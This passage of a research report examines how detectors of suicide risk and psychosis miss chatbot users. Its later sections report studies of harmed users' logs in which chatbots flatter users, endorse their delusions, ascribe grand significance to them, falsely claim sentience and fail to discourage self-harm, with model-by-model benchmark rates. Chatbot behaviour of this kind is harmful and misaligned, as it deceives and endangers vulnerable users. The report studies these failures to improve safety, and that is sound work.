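The Reddit dataset SMHD and the Weibo dataset have a similar design. Both include few people who fall between the at-risk group and the comparison group, such as someone who has slept badly for a week and has a new theory about networks. A detector that scores well on such data could miss far more cases in live traffic, even if the users had the same range of psychiatric histories.

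The likelihood ratio of a flag was almost the same in Spittal and colleagues' case-control studies of self-harm (9.2) as in their cohort studies (9.4). But the negative likelihood ratio, which shows how much the absence of a flag lowers the odds, was 0.2 in the case-control studies and 0.6 in the cohort studies. Not being flagged was therefore much less reassuring in realistic conditions, and a company that checked only its flags would miss this.

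Spittal and colleagues also calculated how often a flag would be right in different populations. Their pooled likelihood ratios for a flag ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, so the table gives results for 6 and 10.

| What the model predicts within a year | Base rate | Flags that are right, ratio of 6 | Flags that are right, ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
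| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 29.4% | 41.0% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53.3% | 65.6% |

The same model's flags are correct about two times in three when it predicts repeated self-harm among recent hospital patients, but about one time in 1,000 when it predicts suicide in the general population. Raising the share of correct flags much higher usually requires a specificity of at least 97%, and at that level the model will probably miss most cases.

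Models can catch more people outside psychiatric care than McHugh and colleagues found, if their designers accept more false alarms. Two South Korean studies in the review tested models on the general population, one of them on people aged 65 and over. The models caught 66% and 60% of suicides, compared with the pooled 45%, but also flagged 21% and 18% of people who did not die by suicide. They used insurance and health-screening records, so they didn't depend on anyone admitting to suicidal thoughts.

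The review has weaknesses. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of its 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and the studies' prediction periods ranged from 30 days to more than a year. Still, the main result agrees with older research. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which Franklin and colleagues analyzed 365 long-term studies and found that predictions of suicide and suicide attempts had not improved in 50 years and that any single risk factor was only marginally better than chance.

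### Deaths without a recorded diagnosis

These studies all measure how well a test catches people who die. Another kind starts with the deaths and looks back for a psychiatric history. *Youth Suicide and Preceding Mental Health Diagnosis* (Chaudhary, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 40,618 suicides among Americans aged 10 to 24 between 2010 and 2021, using a national database compiled from death certificates, coroners' records and police reports. In 24,192 cases, or 59.6%, the files recorded no mental health diagnosis or treatment.

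So a system that monitored only young people with a known diagnosis would have missed most of these deaths. But the figure doesn't show that most of the young people who died were mentally well.

Many of them had shown signs of trouble:

| Recorded in the files | With a documented diagnosis | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 35.8% | 23.8% |
| Had told someone of their suicidal intent | 27.5% | 18.3% |
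| History of suicidal thoughts | 48.2% | 19.9% |
| Earlier suicide attempt | 34.2% | 8.4% |
| Any crisis in the two weeks before death | 29.0% | 25.5% |
| Problems with an intimate partner | 24.5% | 25.7% |

More than 2,000 people without a documented diagnosis had attempted suicide before. Many of them probably had a condition that a doctor could have diagnosed. Some had probably never seen a doctor about it, and others may have had a diagnosis that their families didn't know about or didn't mention to the police. Chaudhary and colleagues list unknown, undiagnosed and unreported illness among the limits of their data. They also counted dependence on alcohol or drugs separately, so someone whose only diagnosis was addiction appears in the last column.

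Access to care also seems to affect who gets diagnosed. The files contained no diagnosis for 72.0% of American Indian and Alaska Native youths and 67.7% of Black youths, compared with 57.2% of white youths. Unequal access to screening and treatment could produce this difference even if illness were equally common in each group, though Chaudhary and colleagues note that poverty and discrimination might also have put some youths at risk who had no mental illness.

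Incomplete files explain part of the share without a diagnosis. When investigators had not recorded the place of death, 91.2% of files also lacked a diagnosis, which suggests that in some cases investigators collected little information of any kind. Excluding these 1,779 deaths reduces the overall share without a diagnosis only from 59.6% to 58.1%, but other files may have been incomplete in less obvious ways.

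The last two rows of the table matter most for detection. Young people without a diagnosis had far fewer recorded suicidal thoughts and attempts than those with one, but almost as many recent crises and slightly more trouble with partners. If the files are accurate, a detector that looks for suicidal language would have had less to find in this group, while one that flagged breakups or arrests would have had about as much. If the files are incomplete, some of the difference may arise because relatives who didn't know about a diagnosis didn't know about suicidal thoughts either.

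### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Deaths that occur years after an interview are a poor model of what a chatbot detector has to catch. The cohort studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled had an average follow-up of 9.1 years. If someone truthfully denied suicidal thoughts at the start, became suicidal six years later and died by suicide, the death would count as a miss, although a detector of present distress would not have failed. McHugh and colleagues think many people who died without having expressed suicidal thoughts probably developed them closer to their deaths.

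We can therefore infer little from the 22% figure about how many suicidal users a chatbot would miss, since a chatbot can read what they write in their last weeks. But reducing the delay doesn't solve the problem on its own. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) reports on a review by the psychologist Joseph Obegi, who found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before. He blames the way clinicians ask about such thoughts. Patients told researchers they feared being shamed or hospitalised.

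People disclose more to a device than to an interviewer. In *Detecting suicidal thoughts*, Gratch, Choo and colleagues (2021) asked 51 adults with major depression about suicidal thoughts six times a day for a week, on their phones. An interviewer then asked them about the same week. Of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on the phone, 58% told the interviewer they had had none. Some may have forgotten a passing thought, and others may have been unwilling to tell a person about it. Either way, frequent private questions identified people whom the interview missed.

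A chatbot is also private and always available, and at least one user told it what she had told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, by Thanksgiving, depressed. But neither they nor her best friend knew how serious it was, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry.

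Anyone who read only the notes of Rottenberg's therapist would have concluded that she gave no warning, but her chats with ChatGPT contained many warnings. However, her death is weak evidence that detectors miss people, because ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, so it had detected the danger at some point. The failure came afterwards, when nothing connected her to a person who could help. She was also in therapy, so she isn't an example of someone with no mental health history.

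It is hard to know how many people confide in chatbots this way. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot for this, though they may have told someone about their feelings. In the unweighted sample, 130 of the 184 who had asked for advice had not talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months, so people may often tell chatbots about distress that no medical record contains.

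The interviews in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* suggest why some adolescents who self-injure confide in chatbots. One participant found a chatbot easier to open up to "because you know it's not human", and another liked being able to complain without feeling like a burden.

In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, however, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends and family or professionals. The study was small and measured intentions, which may differ from behavior. Still, it gives reason not to assume that suicidal users will generally tell a chatbot everything, and a detector can analyze only what they type.

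Chatbots may therefore have better information about suicide risk than the clinicians in older studies had, and their miss rates could be much lower than 54% or 78%. The gap between groups could also be smaller if people outside psychiatric care write as openly as patients do when no human is listening. None of these studies compared how open the two groups are in that situation.

This advantage is much smaller for mania and delusions. A suicidal person usually knows what she is thinking and can choose whether to reveal it, so more privacy may help. Joan doesn't think she has anything to hide. She would describe her discovery as happily to a doctor as to a chatbot, and neither privacy nor frequent questions would make her call it a symptom. The spectrum effect and the distortions of case-control studies still apply to her, because for any condition they depend on how the people in a test's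 study compare with the people it is later used on.

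## Whether missed people show different warning signs

Missed cases have two main explanations. Either the person showed the usual warning signs and nobody checked for them (*overlooked signs*), or the person showed different signs or none at all (*different signs*).

If missed people show the usual signs but are overlooked, they should look like detected people when researchers examine both groups in the same way, and checking everyone for those signs should find most of the missed cases. A company could then run its existing detector on more text or lower the threshold. If missed people show different signs, the two groups should look different, and checking everyone for the usual signs would mostly add false alarms, so the detector would have to learn new signs. For people who show no signs at all, only measures that protect every user would help, such as making the chatbot less flattering.

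A miss rate alone can't separate the two. For a detector that reacts only to the usual signs,

sensitivity = share of cases showing the usual signs × share of those that the detector flags.

Suppose a detector catches 40% of cases among people with no psychiatric history. This could be because only half of these cases show the usual signs and the detector flags 80% of that half, or because 90% show the usual signs and it flags only 44% of those.

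### Patients whom a psychosis service missed

The best evidence for overlooked signs comes from OASIS, a south London service for people aged 14 to 35 who are at high risk of psychosis. Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, studied 1,545 patients who had a first psychotic episode. OASIS had accepted only 119 of them (7.7%) beforehand. The team used software to search all the patients' earlier clinical notes for 65 symptoms and types of substance use. They excluded notes from the six months before the episode because doctors often diagnose psychosis late, so those notes might describe the episode itself.

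| In the earlier notes | Detected by OASIS (119) | Undetected (1,426) |
|---|---|---|
| Any psychotic symptom | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Average time from first psychotic symptom to the six-month cut-off | 18.8 months | 18.4 months |
| Psychotic symptoms among the first signs | 68% | 69% |
| Rambling speech among the first signs | 22% | 7% |
| Loss of pleasure among the first signs | 13% | 4% |

About 1,320 patients had a psychotic symptom in their notes well before the episode, and OASIS had reached only about 100 of them. Inns and colleagues conclude that the existing assessments would also suit the undetected patients if services gave the assessments to the right people. Some patients probably went undetected because they were too old for OASIS. The difference in rambling speech persisted when the team compared the detected patients with 119 similar undetected ones. Relatives may notice rambling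 speech sooner than other symptoms and seek help.

The software could detect whether a note mentioned a symptom, but not the symptom's severity or frequency, which OASIS's criteria require. The undetected patients may therefore have had the same symptoms in a milder form. If so, the spectrum effect could explain some of the misses.

The comparison also leaves out the people most like ordinary chatbot users. Everyone in it had clinical notes from more than six months before the episode, so they had all been in contact with mental health services. Only 31.7% of the first-episode patients had such notes. The rest presumably include many who were already psychotic when they first saw a psychiatrist, and the study can't show whether they had similar early symptoms.

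When the team moved the cut-off to one month before the episode, it could include 2,787 patients, or 55.6%. A similar share of each group still had earlier psychotic symptoms (76.4% of detected and 69.8% of undetected patients), but their first signs differed more. Undetected patients more often started with delusions (39% against 28%), agitation (36% against 20%), hostility (14% against 6%) and elation (11% against 4%). Some of these notes may describe the episode itself. Even so, once the study included people with shorter records, the undetected group looked less like the patients OASIS usually sees.

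### Illness that develops quickly

An earlier study of the same service found a larger difference. *Only a small proportion of patients with first episode psychosis* (Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) examined 338 patients aged 37 or under who came to mental health services in two London boroughs with a first episode of psychosis. OASIS had seen 14 of them (4.1%) while they were still at risk. Another 41 reached OASIS only after they had become psychotic.

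Of the patients with no earlier contact with OASIS, 44% had become psychotic within a month of the first noticeable change in their behaviour. Only 36% had developed symptoms over six months or more, compared with 8 of the 11 at-risk patients whose speed of onset was known (73%). With so few at-risk patients, the size of this difference is very uncertain. But it is consistent with how the patients OASIS had never seen first reached care, which was through emergency services for 45% and through police, courts or prisons for another 18%. Ajnakina and colleagues suggest that OASIS mainly serves people whose psychosis develops slowly.

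The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. People who became ill over four weeks, like Joan, the fictional route planner, would usually have had no psychiatric notes from six months earlier, so Inns and colleagues would have excluded them. The finding of similar early symptoms therefore applies mainly to illnesses that developed more slowly. An illness that develops quickly may still have early signs. If they last only two weeks, a service that waits for a referral may have no time to act on them, but a chatbot that someone uses every night could detect them.

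Some patients may have no milder psychotic symptoms before their first psychotic episode. Rosengard, Malla and colleagues cite evidence in *Association of Pre-onset Subthreshold Psychotic Symptoms With Longitudinal Outcomes* that 30% to 50% of first-episode patients report no such symptoms. These figures depend on what patients remember and recognise as symptoms, so the true share may be lower.

The most direct way to test whether signs are being overlooked is to check everyone. *Sensitivity of the clinical high-risk and familial high-risk approaches for psychotic disorders* pools four studies of how many future psychotic disorders the high-risk criteria identify. In the three studies of real clinics, the criteria identified 5.6% of future cases. The fourth study applied them to a general population sample at age 18 and followed the participants until age 24. Checking everyone identified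 about 14% of future cases, more than the clinics did, but still missed about 86%.

This is weaker evidence against overlooked signs than it seems, because the participants were checked only once in six years, at age 18. In Inns and colleagues' data, psychotic symptoms began on average about two years before the episode. If new cases were spread evenly over the six years, only about a third of the future patients would have had symptoms at age 18, and even a perfect check would have missed the rest. A chatbot detector can check the same person every day, so it wouldn't have this problem.

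Checking more widely would also include people at much lower risk. According to *Prevalence of Individuals at Clinical High-Risk of Psychosis in the General Population*, 1.7% of adolescents and young adults in the general population meet the high-risk criteria, compared with 19.2% of those entering mental health services for the first time.

### Suicides without earlier suicidal behaviour

About half of people who die by suicide have no record of earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts. If they had the same illnesses as the other half but hid them or never received care, the two groups should have similar genetic risks. *Genetic Liabilities to Neuropsychiatric Conditions in Suicide Deaths With No Prior Suicidality* (Coon, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DNA from 2,769 people who died by suicide in Utah between 1998 and 2022. Diagnostic codes and clinical notes showed earlier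 suicidality in 1,432 of them and none in the other 1,337.

The team calculated *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, for 12 conditions and traits. They also scored 19,499 people from the general population as controls. The scores below are in standard deviations above the controls' average, adjusted for sex, age and ancestry.

| Polygenic score for | No earlier suicidality | Earlier suicidality |
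|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Anxiety | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| ADHD | 0.11 | 0.08 |

People with no earlier suicidality had significantly lower scores for depression, anxiety and neuroticism, but the differences for schizophrenia and ADHD could be due to chance. Coon and colleagues conclude that this group had fewer diagnoses because its underlying risk was lower, not because it had the same risk but less access to care.

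The result is evidence against the idea that missed people have the same illness but hidden, though the differences are tiny. The scores explained less than 1% of the variation. With a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person with earlier suicidality would score higher than a randomly chosen person without it only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The group with no earlier suicidality had higher genetic scores for depression and schizophrenia than the controls. This group could be a mix of people just like those with earlier suicidality and people just like the general population. The first kind would make up about 63% of the group based on the depression scores (0.158 divided by 0.249, before rounding), 80% based on schizophrenia, 48% based on anxiety and none based on neuroticism. These estimates are very imprecise, and such a simple mixture is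 probably wrong, but they show how the data could be consistent with a lot of undiagnosed illness. Doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia in 12.8% of the people with earlier suicidality and in far fewer of the others, even though the two groups had similar genetic scores for it.

Some people in the group with no recorded suicidality had probably been suicidal without anyone writing it down, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. The size of the gap also depends on who was included, since the study needed both health records and DNA and so covers only about 18% of the suicides in the period. Genes can't show what anyone said or did in their last weeks, so a lower genetic risk could go with different warning signs or with milder versions of the usual ones.

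Other genetic research is also mixed. A Swedish study described in *Exploring the neurobiological markers of suicidal behaviors in pediatric population* found that the genetic risks for attempting suicide and for dying by it overlap substantially but not completely, with correlations of 0.67 in women and 0.74 in men. *Polygenic Risk, Trait Variables, and External Stressors* (Kim, Galfalvy and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,699 people, found that genetic scores for suicide attempts were associated with both fatal and nonfatal attempts.

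### Similar lives, different records

Data on life circumstances give more direct evidence about warning signs. *Suicide typologies among Medicaid beneficiaries, North Carolina 2014–2017* (Caves Sivaraman, Ranapurwala and colleagues, 2022) studied 328 people aged 25 to 54 who died by suicide after at least a year on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The study combined insurance claims with reports from death investigators and used a statistical method to group people with similar records.

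For each sex, the method produced two groups with broadly similar life events and suicidal behaviour. One group had many psychiatric diagnoses and the other had few. The group with few diagnoses included 55% of the men and 29% of the women.

Signs of illness could easily have been overlooked in the less-diagnosed group. Investigators recorded a mental health problem for 56% of the men and 72% of the women in this group, which suggests that acquaintances often knew of a problem missing from recent insurance claims. Caves Sivaraman and colleagues offer three possible explanations: these people had less contact with health care, they saw doctors who didn't diagnose them, or they had no psychiatric condition. The first two would mean that illness was overlooked. Lack of contact can't fully explain the missing diagnoses, because 56% of the men and 39% of the women in the group had seen a health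 care provider in their last 90 days.

Only 12% of the less-diagnosed men had attempted suicide before, compared with 32% of the other men, but more of them had legal problems (22% against 9%). Among women, the two groups had almost equal rates of earlier attempts. So the usual warning signs may be a better guide to undiagnosed women than to undiagnosed men, though the study is too small to be sure.

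A much larger study gives more support to the idea that missed people show different warning signs. Xiao, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Suicide Decedent Profiles and Signs of Suicidal Intent*, sorted 306,800 American suicides into five groups. The largest group, with 31.7% of the deaths, had the fewest known mental health problems. Only 14.4% of people in it had told someone of their intent in the last month, compared with 29.4% in the group with both mental health and substance problems. But the researchers counted missing information as "no", so people with sparse files would tend to be placed in the largest group.

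Interviews with relatives can fill some of these gaps. *Delineating impulsivity-based pathways to suicide deaths* (Sanz-Gomez, Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews about 391 suicides in Seville. The largest group, 45.5% of the total, was almost entirely men. Most had never attempted suicide before, and they had rarely told anyone they wanted to die, although their intent was strong. Even after such interviews, researchers find no psychiatric diagnosis in 5% to 40% of suicides in Western countries, according to *Occurrence and characteristics of suicidal ideation in psychiatrically healthy individuals*. Undiagnosed illness therefore probably explains many of the deaths without a diagnosis on file, but not all.

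People whose suicides surprise their relatives may still have left warning signs in what they typed. For *Sociodemographic and psychosocial risk factors of railway suicide*, Balt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed those close to 39 people who had died by suicide in the Netherlands. Nine of the deaths seemed to come without warning. Yet 35 of the 39 people had prepared for their deaths, often over weeks or months, and relatives frequently found searches about suicide in their browser histories afterwards. At least five of the nine must therefore have prepared, although the study doesn't report how many of them had searched online.

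Impulsive suicide attempts may come with fewer warning signs. *Comparison of the characteristics of suicide attempters with major depressive disorder* reports that, among people seen in Chinese emergency departments after a suicide attempt, those with no psychiatric diagnosis had acted more impulsively than those with depression. They were also less likely to have had suicidal thoughts or written a note.

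### What follows for chatbot users

For psychosis that develops slowly, the evidence suggests that the warning signs in missed people were overlooked rather than different. A detector that recognises early symptoms in patients could probably recognise many of the same symptoms in people with no known history, if it checked for them and they were strong enough to cross its threshold. For psychosis that develops within weeks, nobody has made the comparison needed to tell whether the signs differ.

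A chatbot company can scan every message and still miss warning signs if its detector has no category for them. That is why Joan's sleeplessness, elation and grand plans went undetected, though any psychiatrist would recognise them.

For suicide, both explanations probably apply. Some people have an undiagnosed illness with the usual signs, while others seem to express less suicidal intent. Breakups, debts and legal trouble could help to identify the second group, but they are also common among people in no danger. If one user in 1,000 is in danger, and people in danger mention a breakup five times as often as others, then only about one in 200 users who mention a breakup is in danger. Life events could add to other evidence, but they couldn't justify an alert on their own.

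### A comparison that could decide

Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing the chat logs of harmed people who had a psychiatric history with the logs of those who did not. They could find these people by asking every new patient in a region about chatbots and by surveying the wider population. They would also have to interview them to establish when each illness began.

Clinicians would then read the logs from the weeks before and after that date without knowing who had a history. They would score the severity of each usual sign and note anything else that worried them. The researchers would mix in logs from similar users who stayed well, because people who know the outcome was bad tend to see too many warning signs. Finally, the researchers would run the detector on the same logs.

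If the detector caught fewer of the people without a history, the clinicians' scores would help to show why:

| What clinicians see in people without a history | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The usual signs, as often and as severe as in people with a history | Overlooked signs | Broader categories, fewer filters, more context |
| The usual signs, but milder | Overlooked signs, near the threshold | A lower threshold, with more false alarms |
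| Other signs that are rare in users who stayed well | Different signs | New labels and training examples |
| Few signs of any kind | Nothing in the text to detect | Protection for all users |

The study wouldn't need to be very large. If 90% of people with a history and 50% of people without one showed the usual signs, 50 logs from each group would be enough to estimate the 40-point difference to within about 16 points. Psychosis, mania and suicidal crises would each need their own comparison, because the answer may differ between them. The planned UCSF and Stanford study of patients' chat logs could supply some of the logs.

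## Why harm that builds up over a conversation is hard to detect

A detector that scores one message at a time can miss a slow decline because no single message looks alarming. Chat logs from harmed users are also hard to classify because the users often sound excited instead of distressed, and because the chatbot's replies seem to help cause the state that the detector has to recognise.

### A decline that never crosses the threshold

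Suppose a detector gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and flags any score above 0.50. Joan, the invented route planner, sends about 100 messages a week, and in her first week their scores average 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02. These figures are also invented.

| Week | A typical message from Joan | Average score | Highest score | Rise since week 1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
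| 1 | Asks for a formula to add up fuel costs | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks why her routes keep making the same shape | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Sees the shape in rivers and veins, and stayed up to map it | 0.17 | 0.29 | 7 |
| 4 | Needs only two hours' sleep, and wants help with a letter to a ministry | 0.29 | 0.43 | 13 |

None of Joan's messages reaches the threshold, yet by the fourth week her average score is 13 standard deviations above her own starting point. The company can't simply lower the threshold to catch her. If 3% of users average 0.29 or more in an ordinary week, perhaps because they write thrillers or sleep badly, 30,000 people in every million have scores like Joan's.

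A detector that reads a few messages together does little better. Even between the third and fourth weeks, when Joan's average score rises fastest, it rises by less than 0.005 every four messages. Her scores vary randomly by more than that from one message to the next.

A detector can combine many pieces of weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose people in Joan's state are 1.2 times as likely as other users to write each of her messages. If 0.07% of users are in that state, one such message raises the probability that its writer is in it to only 0.084%. Fifty independent messages would multiply the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and raise the probability to 86%. But odd messages from the same person often share a single harmless cause, such as a novel in progress. If the 50 messages carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the probability is about 0.4%. How much it helps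 to read the whole conversation therefore depends on how independent the messages are.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South. In the high-risk cases, the information needed to avoid harm was usually already in the user's history, such as an earlier mention of surgery or suicidal thoughts. A system that checked the history could find such a disclosure. Joan made no such disclosure, so a system would have to detect the change in her history instead.

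Chatbots also struggle when a user never states the danger openly. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), every model did badly on a scripted conversation in which the user asked more and more about founding a cult while claiming to be planning a commune or retreat.

Some conversations go wrong almost immediately. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted 810 simulated conversations by how the chatbot's behavior changed. In one group it worsened gradually, but in another it became concerning just after the first turn and stayed that way. A classifier that reads only a few turns at a time could catch the second kind.

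### What 19 harmed users and their chatbots wrote

The fullest evidence on real declines comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviours, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label whether each code applied to a message, with the three preceding messages as context.

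| What the messages showed | How often |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| User expresses suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 69 messages |
| User expresses violent thoughts about others | 82 messages |
| Chatbot flatters or agrees | More than 80% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
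| Chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |

The logs contain about 181,000 user messages, with roughly 400 delusional messages for every suicidal one. A perfect detector of suicidal thoughts would have flagged about one user message in 2,600. Those few messages matter enormously, because one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Two researchers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that Gemini flagged as suicidal, but nobody searched the unflagged messages, so the true count may be higher.

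Many of the delusions were exciting. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, while the team's summaries list emotional distress as a theme in only three. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A detector that looks for sadness or fear would find little in much of this. But none of the 28 codes measures general distress or excitement, so the study doesn't show how often these users sounded happy.

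Grand ideas aren't proof of illness, and a detector must not flag people just for writing fiction. One participant started by using the chatbot to generate stories and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A detector that excluded fiction would have missed the beginning of this change, and there may have been no single message in which the story became a belief.

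Much of the evidence of harm is in the chatbot's messages, as it was in Allan Brooks's chats, so a detector that reads only the user's messages misses it. In one of the 19 logs, for example, the chatbot suggested that a user's idea could be worth billions.

The figure of more than 80% for flattery and agreement needs some caution, though. A caption in the same paper gives it as more than 70%, and the category includes restating what the user has said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages and also happens in harmless conversations. Claims of sentience or historic importance are probably better signs that a user is in trouble, but the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much more common they are in those cases.

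The participants were also a highly selected group. They came forward through a survey, journalists or the Human Line Project, and the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Few participants gave personal details, and the team had no official diagnoses, so it can't use the logs to compare people with and without a psychiatric history. The team says its codes describe these conversations and can't be used to classify a chat as delusional.

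The labels are also imprecise. Agreement among the human raters was moderate to substantial (a kappa of 0.61), and Gemini's agreement with their majority view was slightly lower (0.57). In a random sample of 280 messages, each checked for one code, Gemini applied the code to 49, and the human majority agreed on only 19 of these. Gemini also missed 6 of the 25 messages that the human majority coded. In a companion study, Gemini did better on delusions in users' messages, with a precision of 67% and a sensitivity of 80%. If those figures hold across the logs, the true share of delusional user messages is closer to 13% than 15.5%.

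Even a detector that analyzed every conversation in full would have detected only part of these declines in each one. The 19 users had 4,761 conversations, about 250 each on average, with a median length of 14 messages. If a detector starts over with every new chat, it has no record of the user's starting point.

### How the chatbot changes what the detector must recognise

In an ordinary distribution shift, the people a detector meets differ from those in its training data, but the detector's owner didn't make them different. A person who posts on a depression forum is depressed whether or not anyone later scans the post. In a delusional spiral, the company's own product writes half of the text and may influence the rest. The probability of a whole conversation is a product over its turns:

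P(conversation) = ∏ P(user's message | history) × P(chatbot's reply | history).

When a company updates its chatbot, it changes the chatbot's replies, which in turn changes what users write back. A more flattering version could make more users ill and also change what they write as they become ill. The company therefore can't assume that examples collected before an update will still represent its users afterward.

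The companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure these influences by using the same 19 users' logs to predict whether each message would endorse a delusion. In its model, every delusional message raises the chance of further ones, and its influence then fades. The study estimated four influences separately. The half-life in the table is the number of turns the influenced party takes before one message's effect falls by half.

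| Influence | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated effect, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An effect of 1.09 in log-odds roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion. If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the influence of its earlier replies on later ones builds up to about four times that of a single reply. This accumulated influence stayed correlated over 17 of the chatbot's messages, far longer than a four-message window can show. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safeguards should look for gradual escalation across turns as well as single bad messages.

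Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made it fit the logs much worse. This supports the idea that chatbots help cause delusions, but it isn't proof. If a user was sleeping less each night, growing mania could have made both the user's messages and the replies more delusional, and this might look like influence in the model. Deliberately leading people into delusions to settle the question would be unethical.

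A safer experiment is to improve the chatbot. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took account of the user's current level of it. This supports the view that the course of a conversation depends partly on the chatbot.

Certain replies may also keep users talking. In the 19 users' logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users who were already absorbed could have prompted such replies, so it is again unclear which caused which.

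### How newer chatbots respond to the same histories

Replaying old conversations to new models shows how much the chatbot's replies can change. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each, from 18 of the harmed users. At every user message, the model under test replied to the real history up to that point, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed a given behaviour. The new replies never went back into the conversation, so every model received the same user messages.

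| Model | Endorses a delusion | Ascribes grand significance | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 29.6% | 32.6% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
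| Qwen3.5-397B, low reasoning | 19.4% | 24.5% | 26.7% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

The first row makes the newer models look better than they are. Moore and colleagues chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would score lower. The original chatbots may also have used memory or hidden instructions that the replay left out. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the team ran it again. The rerun is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 did much better than that baseline, and Grok 4.20 did worse. Newer models weren't always safer, since GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%). Companies have released newer models since these tests.

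DelusionEval tests chatbots' replies, not detectors, but its results suggest how a detector could fail after a chatbot is updated. Suppose a detector had learned from the original logs that a chatbot endorsing a delusion is a sign of trouble. In the stretches of conversation chosen for that behaviour, it would find the sign in 85% of the original replies but in about 1% of GPT-5.4's, although the users' messages are identical. In real use, the better replies might help some of those users recover, but the detector would probably miss many of those who didn't.

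GPT-5.4 also behaved worse with a longer history. When Moore and colleagues gave it another 350 earlier messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Every 100 extra messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the team allowed for how the original chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation. The team did not test longer histories on other models.

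Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that a longer conversation history made some models safer. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed each time by the same 12 worrying messages. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

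GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast was already at 1.65 with no history. By contrast, with 50 turns of history, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 1.96 to 2.79.

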